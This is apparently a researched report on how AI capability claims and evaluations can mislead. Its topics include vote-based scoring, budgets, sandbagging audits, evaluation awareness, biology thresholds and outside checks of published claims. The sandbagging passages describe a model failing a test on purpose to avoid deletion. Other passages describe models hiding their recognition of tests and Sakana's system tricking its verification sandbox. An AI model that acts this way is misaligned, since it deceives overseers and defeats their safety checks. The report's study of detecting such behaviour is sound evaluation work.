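Limits on moves are also part of the budget. To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the human baseline number of moves on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible because an agent that slow would earn less than 4% for the level anyway. But an agent has to finish the early levels to reach the later ones, which count for most of the score. If an agent needed six times the baseline to work out the first of five levels and then played the other four as efficiently as a person, it would score about 93%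 on the game without the limit and zero with it.

For dangerous abilities, OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate. If an attack costs $200 per try and works 5% of the time, each success costs $4,000 on average. If another setup costs $3,000 per try and works half the time, each success costs $6,000. The second setup succeeds ten times as often, but the first is cheaper for an attacker if failed attempts have no other consequences.

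### One answer against 32 or 64

Companies have also given their own model more attempts than a rival's. In December 2023, Google announced that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, against 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. Google had run Gemini on each question 32 times and used the most common answer if enough of the answers agreed. Otherwise, it used a single answer. GPT-4 had answered each question once, after seeing five worked examples.

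Google's technical report gave scores for Gemini and GPT-4 under two methods. GPT-4 led by 86.4% to 83.7% when each model gave one answer per question, and Gemini led by 90.0% to 87.3% when each model was sampled 32 times per question. Google's headline comparison used Gemini's 32-sample score and GPT-4's single-answer score.

In February 2025, xAI published a chart of results on that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Some of Grok 3's scores were based on the most common of 64 answers to each problem, but the chart left out the equivalent score for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. TechCrunch reported that o3-mini-high scored higher when each model gave only one answer per problem. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts, although those compared only OpenAI's own models.

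Voting can greatly raise a score without any change to the model. Suppose that on eight of a test's ten questions, a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and various wrong answers otherwise. On the other two, it is right 10% of the time and usually makes the same mistake. If it answers each question once, its average score is 50%. If it answers each question 64 times and the most common answer counts, it will almost always get the first eight right and the last two wrong, for a score of 80%. This is a legitimate way to use a model if the customer is willing to pay for 64 answers, but the resulting score should not be compared with a rival's score from single answers.

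### What makes a score repeatable

To repeat a test, an outsider needs to know every choice behind the score, including the model version, the effort setting, the scoring rule and how the tester combined several attempts. Under OpenAI's playbook, testers should report most of these. They should also report how they handled refusals, leaks and reward hacking, since those decisions can halve an estimate, as happened with METR's estimate for GPT-5.4. A margin of error helps a reader judge whether a second result agrees with the first.

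OpenAI's launch post for Astra, some of whose scores the company later corrected, documents the test setup well for a few rows of its results table. For the coding test FrontierCode, the post includes the extra instructions OpenAI gave the model. For SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, the post reports 88.0% for one attempt and 99.2% within four, and the post's table uses the lower figure. The next table shows whether the post gives the details an outsider would need for three other rows, based only on what the post states.

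| Detail | ARC-AGI-3 | ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | Internal data science tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort setting | Best of any | Best of any | Best of any |
| Tasks | Named, but not which set | 20 flaws in 13 Chrome releases | Not described |
| Harness | OpenAI's, for Astra only | Not stated | Not stated |
| Budget | Not stated | 300 turns | Not stated |
| Attempts | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
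| Scoring rule | Human baseline mentioned, no formula | Running the attacker's own code | Not stated |
| Margin of error | None | None | None |

ARC Prize fills most of the gaps in the first column. It publishes the scoring formula, the testing software, the cost of each run and replays of the games. Its table also shows what "best of any" means in practice. According to The Next Web, the draft OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave Astra's score as 98.6%, which matches the run at maximum effort. The published post gave 99.9%, which matches the run at high effort. Outsiders can't repeat either run exactly because the games are hidden, but they can run the same software on the public set.

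Astra's score of 39.0% on ExploitBench would be 7.8 of the 20 flaws, so OpenAI must have made several attempts at each flaw or given partial credit. If every attempt either passed or failed, the smallest number of attempts that fits this score and Sol's two scores of 5.5% and 11.5% is 200, or ten per flaw, which OpenAI could easily have confirmed but did not.

Outsiders cannot reproduce the data science score. OpenAI reports 40.9% for Astra and 34.7% for Claude Fable 5 but does not say how many tasks there were, who wrote them or whether both models had the same tools. OpenAI could publish those details and a sample question while keeping the tasks private.

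## Can tests show what a system cannot do?

A developer that wants a high score has every reason to find the best harness and pay for a generous budget. The incentive is reversed when it claims that a system cannot do something dangerous. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that companies' safety plans often tie safeguards to the results of dangerous-capability tests. If a model stays below the danger threshold, its developer can release it sooner and with fewer restrictions. The developer can get that result without lying, by putting little effort into drawing out what the model can do.

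Companies also have reasons to look hard for dangerous abilities. A missed danger could lead to a disaster that the company is blamed for, and OpenAI even retrained its own gpt-oss models for harmful uses, as a test, before releasing them. Outsiders can't see how much a company wanted to find a problem, but if it publishes the details, they can compare the harness and budget it used in its danger tests with those it used to get its launch scores. If a company gave its model days to work on a benchmark but only two hours on a danger test, it has not properly tested its claim that the model lacks the dangerous ability.

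### What a run of failures proves

Suppose testers ask a model to break into a simulated computer network 100 times, and it fails every time. If the attempts are independent and each has a chance p of success, the chance of 100 failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%.

The testers can reasonably rule out a success rate above 3%, but not a rate of 1% or 2%. For other numbers of attempts, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of attempts.

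A success rate of 1% can be dangerous if attackers can keep trying. A model with that rate has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 tries (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). The table shows how many attempts testers need to run without a single success before they can conclude that 500 tries don't pose a serious threat.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound per attempt | Chance of a success in 500 tries at that rate |
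|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 78% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 39% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

To keep the attackers' chance of success at 5% or less, testers need about 58 times as many attempts as the attackers will make. Few testers could run that many attempts at long tasks. How much this matters depends on the task. Someone attacking a website can often try again easily and will know at once when an attempt works, while someone who has to test each design in a laboratory gets far fewer tries.

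The bound also applies only to the tasks, setup and budget that the testers used. Repeated tries at the same few tasks are less informative than tries at different ones.

### When the setup hides an ability

More attempts do not help if the setup itself prevents success. Suppose testers think there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability, and a 10% chance that their harness or prompts would hide it completely. If the setup works, a capable model would succeed in a fifth of its attempts. After 100 failures, only two explanations remain plausible: the model lacks the ability (initially 50% likely), or it has the ability and the setup hides it (initially 5% likely). The chance that the model has the ability is now 5/55, or about 9%. Another 10,000 failures with the same setup would leave it at about 9%, and only a better setup could lower it.

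Evaluators call this problem under-elicitation, and OpenAI describes avoidable cases as a "measurement failure". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that poor elicitation can make testers badly underestimate a model, or badly overestimate it if the setup is tuned too closely to one test. As a simple precaution, testers can have a person complete the task with the same tools, which at least shows that the task is possible.

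Sandbagging is harder to deal with, because the model's behaviour hides the ability. Taylor and colleagues describe several ways it could arise. A model might underperform strategically, or a dishonest developer might train it to fool evaluators. It could also happen by accident, if a developer tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model but only makes it harder to reach. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that worked out all the correct answers to a test but submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, though nobody had told it to preserve itself.

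### The auditing games

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic played a two-team game to find out whether testers could catch sandbagging. One team of three or four people prepared five models, training some of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a secret password. With the password, a sandbagging model had to score at least ten percentage points higher on at least one test, to prove it still had the ability. The other models were benign and had to score within five points of the originals, but they could have odd habits that might arouse suspicion.

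The second team, of similar size, had to work out which models were sandbagging. In a practice game with simple models, it missed one of the two sandbaggers. In the first phase of the final game, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal values. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three benign models. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models further. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly, the same result as accusing every model without examining any of them.

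The first result shows that capable testers with several weeks of working time and access to the models' internals could not be relied on to find hidden abilities. It does not show that their methods were worse than guessing, because a person flipping a coin for each model would get one or none right about 19% of the time. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that five models are too few to estimate a detection rate.

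The testers were much better at recovering hidden abilities than at identifying which models were sandbagging. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. The same training sometimes improved benign models too, which led to false accusations. This confusion matters less for a safety decision, because if one demonstration raises a model's score on a dangerous task, the higher score is the relevant one, whether the model was hiding something or only needed an example. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove any sandbagging, even if they cannot tell whether there was any.

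But the demonstration has to come from the same kind of task as the test. Training on tasks where the models were not sandbagging did not recover the hidden abilities. The games used questions with clear correct answers, so a stronger model could supply demonstrations. For a task that no expert has completed, such as designing a new kind of weapon, testers have no correct example to train on, and making one would be reckless.

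Real sandbagging may also differ from the version in the games. The researchers suspect that abilities locked behind a password are easier to recover than those a model hides in pursuit of its own goals. On the other hand, they trained the models directly to underperform, so there was no written reasoning about it for testers to find. A model that has to reason its way to a wrong answer might reveal the sandbagging in what it writes.

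### Models that recognise a test

A model can choose to fail a test only if it has some idea that it is taking one. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would fail on purpose if given a reason to. The prompts indicated that a high score might lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on two versions of the test and 99.6% on a third. Apollo also found moderate or stronger signs in the model's written reasoning that it recognised an alignment test in 52% of these samples, and in none of the comparison samples.

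The scores are good evidence that GPT-5.5 does not deliberately fail questions like these. The 52% makes it riskier to generalise, because a model that recognises a test of its honesty may answer honestly for that reason. But nearly all the samples without visible signs of awareness must also have been correct. If awareness was equally common in all three versions, more than 99% of those samples were correct even in the version with errors. Awareness was therefore probably not the only reason the answers were honest, unless the model often recognised the test without writing this down.

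Models sometimes recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS reports that in the UK institute's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified 72% and mentioned it in 11% of interactions. The number of such remarks can therefore fall even when models are recognising more tests.

In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) described newer tests of models before their release. In 96% of runs in one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The model could have considered this without believing it or changing its behaviour, and the figure is not evidence that it hides any skill in biology. It would be useful to compare runs in which the model suspects a test with runs in which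 it does not, but that is almost impossible here because only about four runs in 100 would be available for the second group.

Anthropic has its own measure, using tools that read a model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit of Mythos 5.2, a judge linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the Mythos 5.2 system card gives little or no indication of whether awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, since readers need the size and direction of the effect to correct for it.

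Other experiments suggest that awareness of being tested can make a model look safer than it is. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed a model's awareness and decreased when they increased it. These results concern behaviour rather than capability, but testers could use the same method on a dangerous-capability test by suppressing awareness and seeing whether the score rises. They would need white-box access, which Apollo Research (2026) wants outside evaluators to have for this reason.

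### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the higher biology threshold

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need to make a novel weapon. Anthropic writes these definitions itself, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an August change to the CB-2 definition.

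On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and judged that it had not reached CB-2. The evidence included an exercise in which participants worked with the model on a scenario about either rare earths or bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results from the system card. No report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". For example, the model cited research that was only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of a minor variation on existing work.

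The results on speed are less reassuring. Graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 days for reports produced with Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Since 16 hours is two working days, the graders' estimate implies that the model made the work about seven times faster.

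The sample is small. Even if each of the 32 participants had written a separate report and none contained a feasible plan, the chance that the next report would contain one could still be as high as about 9% (the 95% upper bound). The graded scores are more informative than this count, because the best score of 3 out of 10 suggests that nobody came close.

The setup may have held the participants back. They reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributes to particular products and tools, not necessarily to the model's abilities. A determined group could fix such problems and would have months to work with the model. The exercise is therefore better evidence of what these participants could do in 16 hours than of what the well-resourced team in Anthropic's definition could do.

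Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below the threshold, but is not convinced that this method would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance. He also asks what score would have put the model above the threshold. Under the STREAM standard, developers should answer that kind of question. Without a figure set in advance, Anthropic could describe almost any modest improvement as still falling short.

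Anthropic had reached the same judgement about Mythos 5.1 two months earlier, and *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined the public evidence. The reviewers agree with the conclusion but find that it depends too heavily on a few experts, perhaps fewer than ten, of whom only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. They also suspect that a task on designing RNA sequences did not draw out the model's full ability. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model had a two-hour limit on tool use and a million tokens, which cost $50. The reviewers estimate that the people had between two and ten times the model's resources, and ask Anthropic to show how the score changes with a larger budget.

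Their most serious complaint is that Anthropic disclosed no outside check of the biology judgement, although it had given outsiders a version of Mythos 5.1 to test for other risks. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) published an outside negative claim, but it concerned the automation of AI research and development, not biology. METR had API access and some information from Anthropic, and it thought, with some uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate that work.

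Anthropic kept the biological safeguards on its 5.1 models even though its *System Card* (2026) placed them below the CB-2 threshold "with some uncertainty". *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the public gets Fable, which is the same model as Mythos but with strong biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for Mythos. These precautions reduce the harm from a mistaken judgement, but they would not stop an approved organisation from misusing Mythos.

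*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that Anthropic also added protections for the earlier Mythos 5, despite judging it below CB-2. The post proposes formal warning levels between the two thresholds, based on how far a model removes particular obstacles to making a weapon. These would suit the evidence better than a single cutoff, because tests can show that a model has overcome one obstacle long before anyone can confidently say whether it has overcome them all.

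### How long a negative claim lasts

Even a well-supported negative claim applies to a particular model at a particular time. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models. They used 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend to show how each effect had changed. They counted a finding as expired if, according to the trend, the effect had shrunk to a fifth or less of its original size by September 2026.

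By this measure, 44% of the findings had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted and 6% had become stronger. Most of the expired findings were about tasks that models did poorly, such as counting letters, doing arithmetic in unusual number bases or finding a fact in the middle of a long document. In 2023, for example, researchers found that 55% of the references in literature reviews written by ChatGPT using GPT-3.5 were fake. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, fake references were rare.

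GPT-3.5 did invent those references, so the original researchers were not necessarily wrong. The mistake is to repeat their finding as a fact about language models in general. The 44% may not apply to less famous findings, because developers have more reason to fix well-known failures. Queen and Zou classified findings by the overall trend, so some individual models still show effects that count as expired.

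Much published research evaluates models that already have newer versions by the time it appears. In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) examined 1,845 publications that evaluated language models. The median age of the newest model in each publication, measured at the time of publication, more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, then fell slightly in 2026. Of the 2026 publications whose model had an identifiable successor, 97% appeared after the successor's release. Readers therefore can't assume that a limit found in the older model still applies to its successor, though the successor isn't always better at the task.

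Faster peer review would solve only part of this problem. Of the journal articles with usable records that appeared after a successor's release, 80.6% were already behind when the journal received them. Researchers can keep a negative claim current by publishing a test that others can rerun on each new model, along with the version and date of every result.

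## What happened when outsiders checked specific claims

Outsiders have checked several well-known claims in some detail. The older cases are weak evidence of what AI can do today, but each left a record of the developer's claim, the outside test and the developer's reply.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis, a severe reaction to infection, is a leading cause of death in American hospitals. In 2018, the medical-records company Epic Systems released a model that scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes so staff can start treatment early. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, which means a patient with sepsis would get a higher score than a patient without it 76% to 83% of the time.

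University of Michigan researchers tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports that the model scored 0.63 on area under the curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With alerts set at a level Epic recommended, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of those alerts were for patients who had sepsis.

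Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic used billing records to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model tested this way can get credit for flagging patients doctors are already treating. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

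According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic objected that the researchers had set the alert threshold low and that each hospital needs to tune it. Epic also noted that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might have missed. Tuning the threshold changes the number of false alarms, but it would not have raised the AUROC of 0.63, which covers every possible threshold.

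Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 and reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests. This claim has held up much better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and found an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. The first version scored 0.65 to 0.84 at the same hospitals.

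These results still depend on how the researchers counted. Following Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available. This removed between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases at the four health systems. They also judged the model by each patient's stay as a whole. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) got 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they judged every score separately. A nurse looking at a score can't know whether it will be that patient's highest.

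By August 2025, Epic reported, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model, four years after the Michigan study.

### Reflection 70B

On September 5, 2024, Matt Shumer, the head of the startup HyperWrite, released a language model called Reflection 70B. He wrote that it "beats GPT-4o on every benchmark tested", according to Davison's *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices*. The evidence was scores from Shumer's own tests. VentureBeat published the scores with attribution because it did not have the time or resources to run its own tests, as it later explained in *Reflection 70B model maker breaks silence amid fraud accusations*.

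Shumer had also published the model's weights, so outsiders could test them within days. The Decoder (2024) reported that Artificial Analysis found the model did worse than Llama 3.1 70B, the Meta model it was supposedly based on. Shumer replied that the upload had gone wrong and mixed the weights of several models. He then gave selected testers private access to a version that he said worked better.

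Testers of the private version couldn't see which model was answering them. Some users got responses suggesting that the service was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive AI supplied the training data and ran the service, denied this in a post-mortem but accepted that some of the strange behaviour was reproducible, according to VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report*. He also said that Shumer had no access to the code or servers at the time.

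In October, Shumer conceded that the model "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported", according to The Decoder's *World's best open-source model falls short of promised performance* (2024). The downloadable weights were enough for outsiders to reach that conclusion without settling the question about Claude. If Shumer had offered only the private service, outsiders would have found it much harder to tell a faulty upload from a false claim.

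### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems, most of them unpublished. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model could solve more than 25% of them, when no other model on the market could solve more than about 2%. OpenAI's Mark Chen said o3 reached this score with "aggressive test-time compute settings". In April 2025, Epoch tested the version customers could use, and it solved about 10%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*.

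Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI's result may have differed from Epoch's because OpenAI used a better harness, more computing power or a different set of problems. OpenAI used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. This difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The released model scored 10% in Epoch's test, which is about 29 of the 290 problems. Even if all 29 had been in the earlier set, they would make up only 16% of it.

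ARC Prize, which had tested o3 before its release, said the public version was also a different model and that every version on sale used less computing than the one it had tested. OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said the company had optimised the product for speed and everyday use, which could lower some scores. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower score that matched Epoch's. The 25% score may therefore have been accurate for a model and an amount of computing that customers never got.

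Epoch allowed models 100,000 tokens per problem until November 2025, when it raised the limit tenfold because newer models kept running out. Its 10% figure for o3 is therefore fair evidence of what the model could do under a modest token limit, but weaker evidence of the most it could do.

Epoch has also found faults in 42% of the problems. In June 2026, it corrected 135 and removed another 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Such errors could have lowered both OpenAI's score and Epoch's.

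### Who owned the FrontierMath problems

When OpenAI announced the o3 score, few people knew that it had paid for the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and can see the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was then finalising. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's role, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying, and Epoch admitted that it should have told them.

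Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept the agreement. Even without training on the problems, OpenAI could have used them to choose between versions of a model, which would also inflate its score.

Epoch has since checked newer models for over-fitting by comparing their scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI holds with their scores on problems whose solutions it doesn't. On the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems with solutions OpenAI holds and 42% of the others, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. On the hardest tier, it solved 25% and 55%, respectively. Epoch reports that neither difference is statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, had solved 18% and 50% on the hardest tier, and Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports no evidence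 of over-fitting.

This is reassuring, but a comparison using small groups of problems can miss a moderate advantage. OpenAI lacks the solutions to only 53 of the 290 easier problems, so the margin of error on the ten-point difference is about 15 points either way. On the hardest tier, the models scored higher on the held-out problems, the opposite of what a leak would cause. Those problems are probably easier for these models, and if so, the comparison could miss a small leak. None of these results concerns o3 itself.

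### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese startup Sakana AI introduced a system that writes CUDA kernels, small programs that carry out calculations on Nvidia's chips. Sakana said its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard tool for building AI models. It published the kernels, a paper, and a leaderboard.

Users of X tested the kernels, and one user measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI traced the problem to a subtle bug in the code. A user called main_horse found that the system had been cheating, and Sakana thanked this user in an update reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025). The system had found a flaw in the test program's memory handling that, in some cases, let a kernel skip the correctness check.

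Sakana had failed to notice that its system was reward hacking. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that the company admitted the system had found ways to "trick the verification sandbox". Sakana probably wasn't trying to deceive its readers, since it published the kernels that exposed the problem. But it could have run the same check as the outsiders before the launch, and a hundredfold speed-up was a good reason to do so.

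### Erdős problems and First Proof

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten Erdős problems that nobody had solved, and had partly solved 11 more. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. His website marks a problem as "open" if he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed.

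The people who did the work knew they were looking for existing solutions. Howlett (2026), in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*, describes how Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University noticed a problem that looked too easy to be unsolved and asked ChatGPT whether anyone had solved it. Sawhney then searched for more solutions with Mark Sellke, who was working at OpenAI. By the time Weil posted about the work, "found" had come to mean that the model had discovered the solutions itself. Weil deleted the post, and OpenAI's *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes the result as "locating previously published solutions to 10 problems".

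Checking a proof in Lean doesn't prevent this mistake, because Lean verifies that the proof is correct, not that it is new. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, which another AI system translated into Lean. Problem 397 turned out to be from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Lists of open problems often contain such errors. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) collected 2,261 conjectures that one AI model had labelled open, and a stronger model rejected 337 of them, or 15%.

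In February 2026, 11 mathematicians launched a challenge called First Proof. They posed ten questions that they had answered but not yet published, and gave AI systems about a week to solve them. OpenAI posted ten attempts. According to Scientific American, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six had "a high chance of being correct". Six days later, OpenAI said in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it no longer had confidence in one of the six, citing the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. Experts judged about five to be correct.

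OpenAI also disclosed that its staff had suggested the model retry promising strategies, had asked it to expand some proofs after hearing from experts, and had picked the best of a few attempts for some problems. First Proof's rules prohibited human mathematical input. The five proofs therefore show what the model and OpenAI's staff could do together, and readers can't tell how many the model would have produced by itself.

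For a second round, the organisers ran the tests themselves and recruited 30 experts to grade the answers. Only OpenAI and three academic groups agreed to the stricter rules, Scientific American reports. Six or seven of the ten problems received an essentially correct answer from at least one system, though no single system necessarily solved that many.

A success rate on a fixed list of problems can give a very different impression from a series of announced successes. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 68 Erdős problems in advance and allowed $300 for each. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, or about 3%. Google DeepMind ran its research agent Aletheia on 700 problems and classified 13 as "addressed". *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that eight of the 13 already had solutions in the literature, and that nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open. The figure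 of 13 out of 700 is therefore not a success rate for proving new results.

### AlphaChip

In June 2021, Google researchers led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie published a method for laying out computer chips, later named AlphaChip, in the journal Nature. Designers have to place a chip's large memory blocks so that the wires between its parts stay short and uncrowded. The researchers trained an AI system to place the blocks one at a time. They reported that in under six hours the system produced layouts that matched or beat those of human experts on power use, performance and area. Much of their evidence came from Google's own AI chips, whose designs are secret.

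In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California San Diego tried to check Google's claim about its chip-layout method. They rebuilt parts missing from Google's published code and ran the method on designs they could obtain. It often did worse than simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes to a layout and applies a stricter standard over time for keeping them.

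Satrajit Chatterjee, a Google researcher, had led an internal study that was also critical. Google declined to publish it and dismissed him in 2022. He sued, and Google said it had good cause to dismiss him. Igor Markov, who works for the chip-design software company Synopsys, later argued that the Nature paper left out important details and used weak comparisons.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, answered the critics in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). They objected that the San Diego team had skipped pre-training, in which the system is trained on other chips before it lays out a new one. They said the team had also used much less computing, stopped training too early and relied on designs for older manufacturing processes. They also noted that Google had used AlphaChip layouts in several generations of its chips. Nature reviewed the original paper a second time,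 left it in place and published an addendum.

The critics reply that, according to the notes accompanying Google's code, training from scratch could match the published results on one public design. Google did not release a pre-trained model until 2024, so the San Diego team could not have used it in its original test.

Each side concludes more than its evidence supports. Google's engineers probably wouldn't keep using a tool that made their chips worse, so the method is probably useful to them, but that doesn't show that it beats the best alternative given the same time and computing power. In the San Diego test, the published code, run without pre-training, did not reliably beat older methods on the available designs. That leaves open how well the full method works on modern designs. In a fair test, outside engineers would choose several modern designs, give every method the same time and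 computing power, and compare the finished layouts.

### Two claims that held up

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements with more pairs than it allows. The same month, The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

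OpenAI published remarks from several mathematicians with its announcement, including Noga Alon, Melanie Wood and Thomas Bloom, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. Bloom's support is particularly valuable because he had publicly corrected OpenAI seven months earlier. This time, OpenAI asked experts to look at the result before announcing it. As with the later Navier–Stokes proof, their review confirms the mathematics but not OpenAI's account of how the model found it.

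In the other claim, OpenAI rated the cyberattack danger from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical". Such a rating needs checking too, since a company might exaggerate a danger to advertise how powerful its model is. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute described its test of both models in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is the institute's hardest simulated company network, a hardened system in which the designers had planted no weaknesses. Both models broke in without help in every run they completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The institute concluded that this supports OpenAI's rating.

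The institute also disclosed that a setup error had given the models more access at the start than intended. It had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. All of this made the attack easier than a real one would be for an ordinary customer. It was still not easy, since GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded on this network. A rerun with the error fixed would show how much the extra access mattered.

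### How often do claims fail?

The table lists the main claims in this section.

| Claim | What outsiders found | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Epic sepsis model, version 1: AUROC of 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 | Definition of sepsis and its onset |
| Epic sepsis model, version 2: 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 | Broadly confirmed |
| Reflection 70B beats GPT-4o on every test | Worse than Llama 3.1 70B | Never fully explained; Shumer blamed the upload |
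| o3 solves over 25% of FrontierMath | About 10% | Different model; probably a different budget and harness |
| Sakana's kernels are 10–100 times faster | A threefold slowdown in one test | Reward hacking |
| GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems | Ten solutions were already published | Misreading of "found" and "open" |
| Six First Proof answers probably correct | About five | Mistake in a proof |
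| AlphaChip matches or beats human experts | Disputed | No agreed test on modern designs |
| Unit distance conjecture is false | Confirmed | – |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are "Critical" cyber risks | Supported | Setup error made the test easier |

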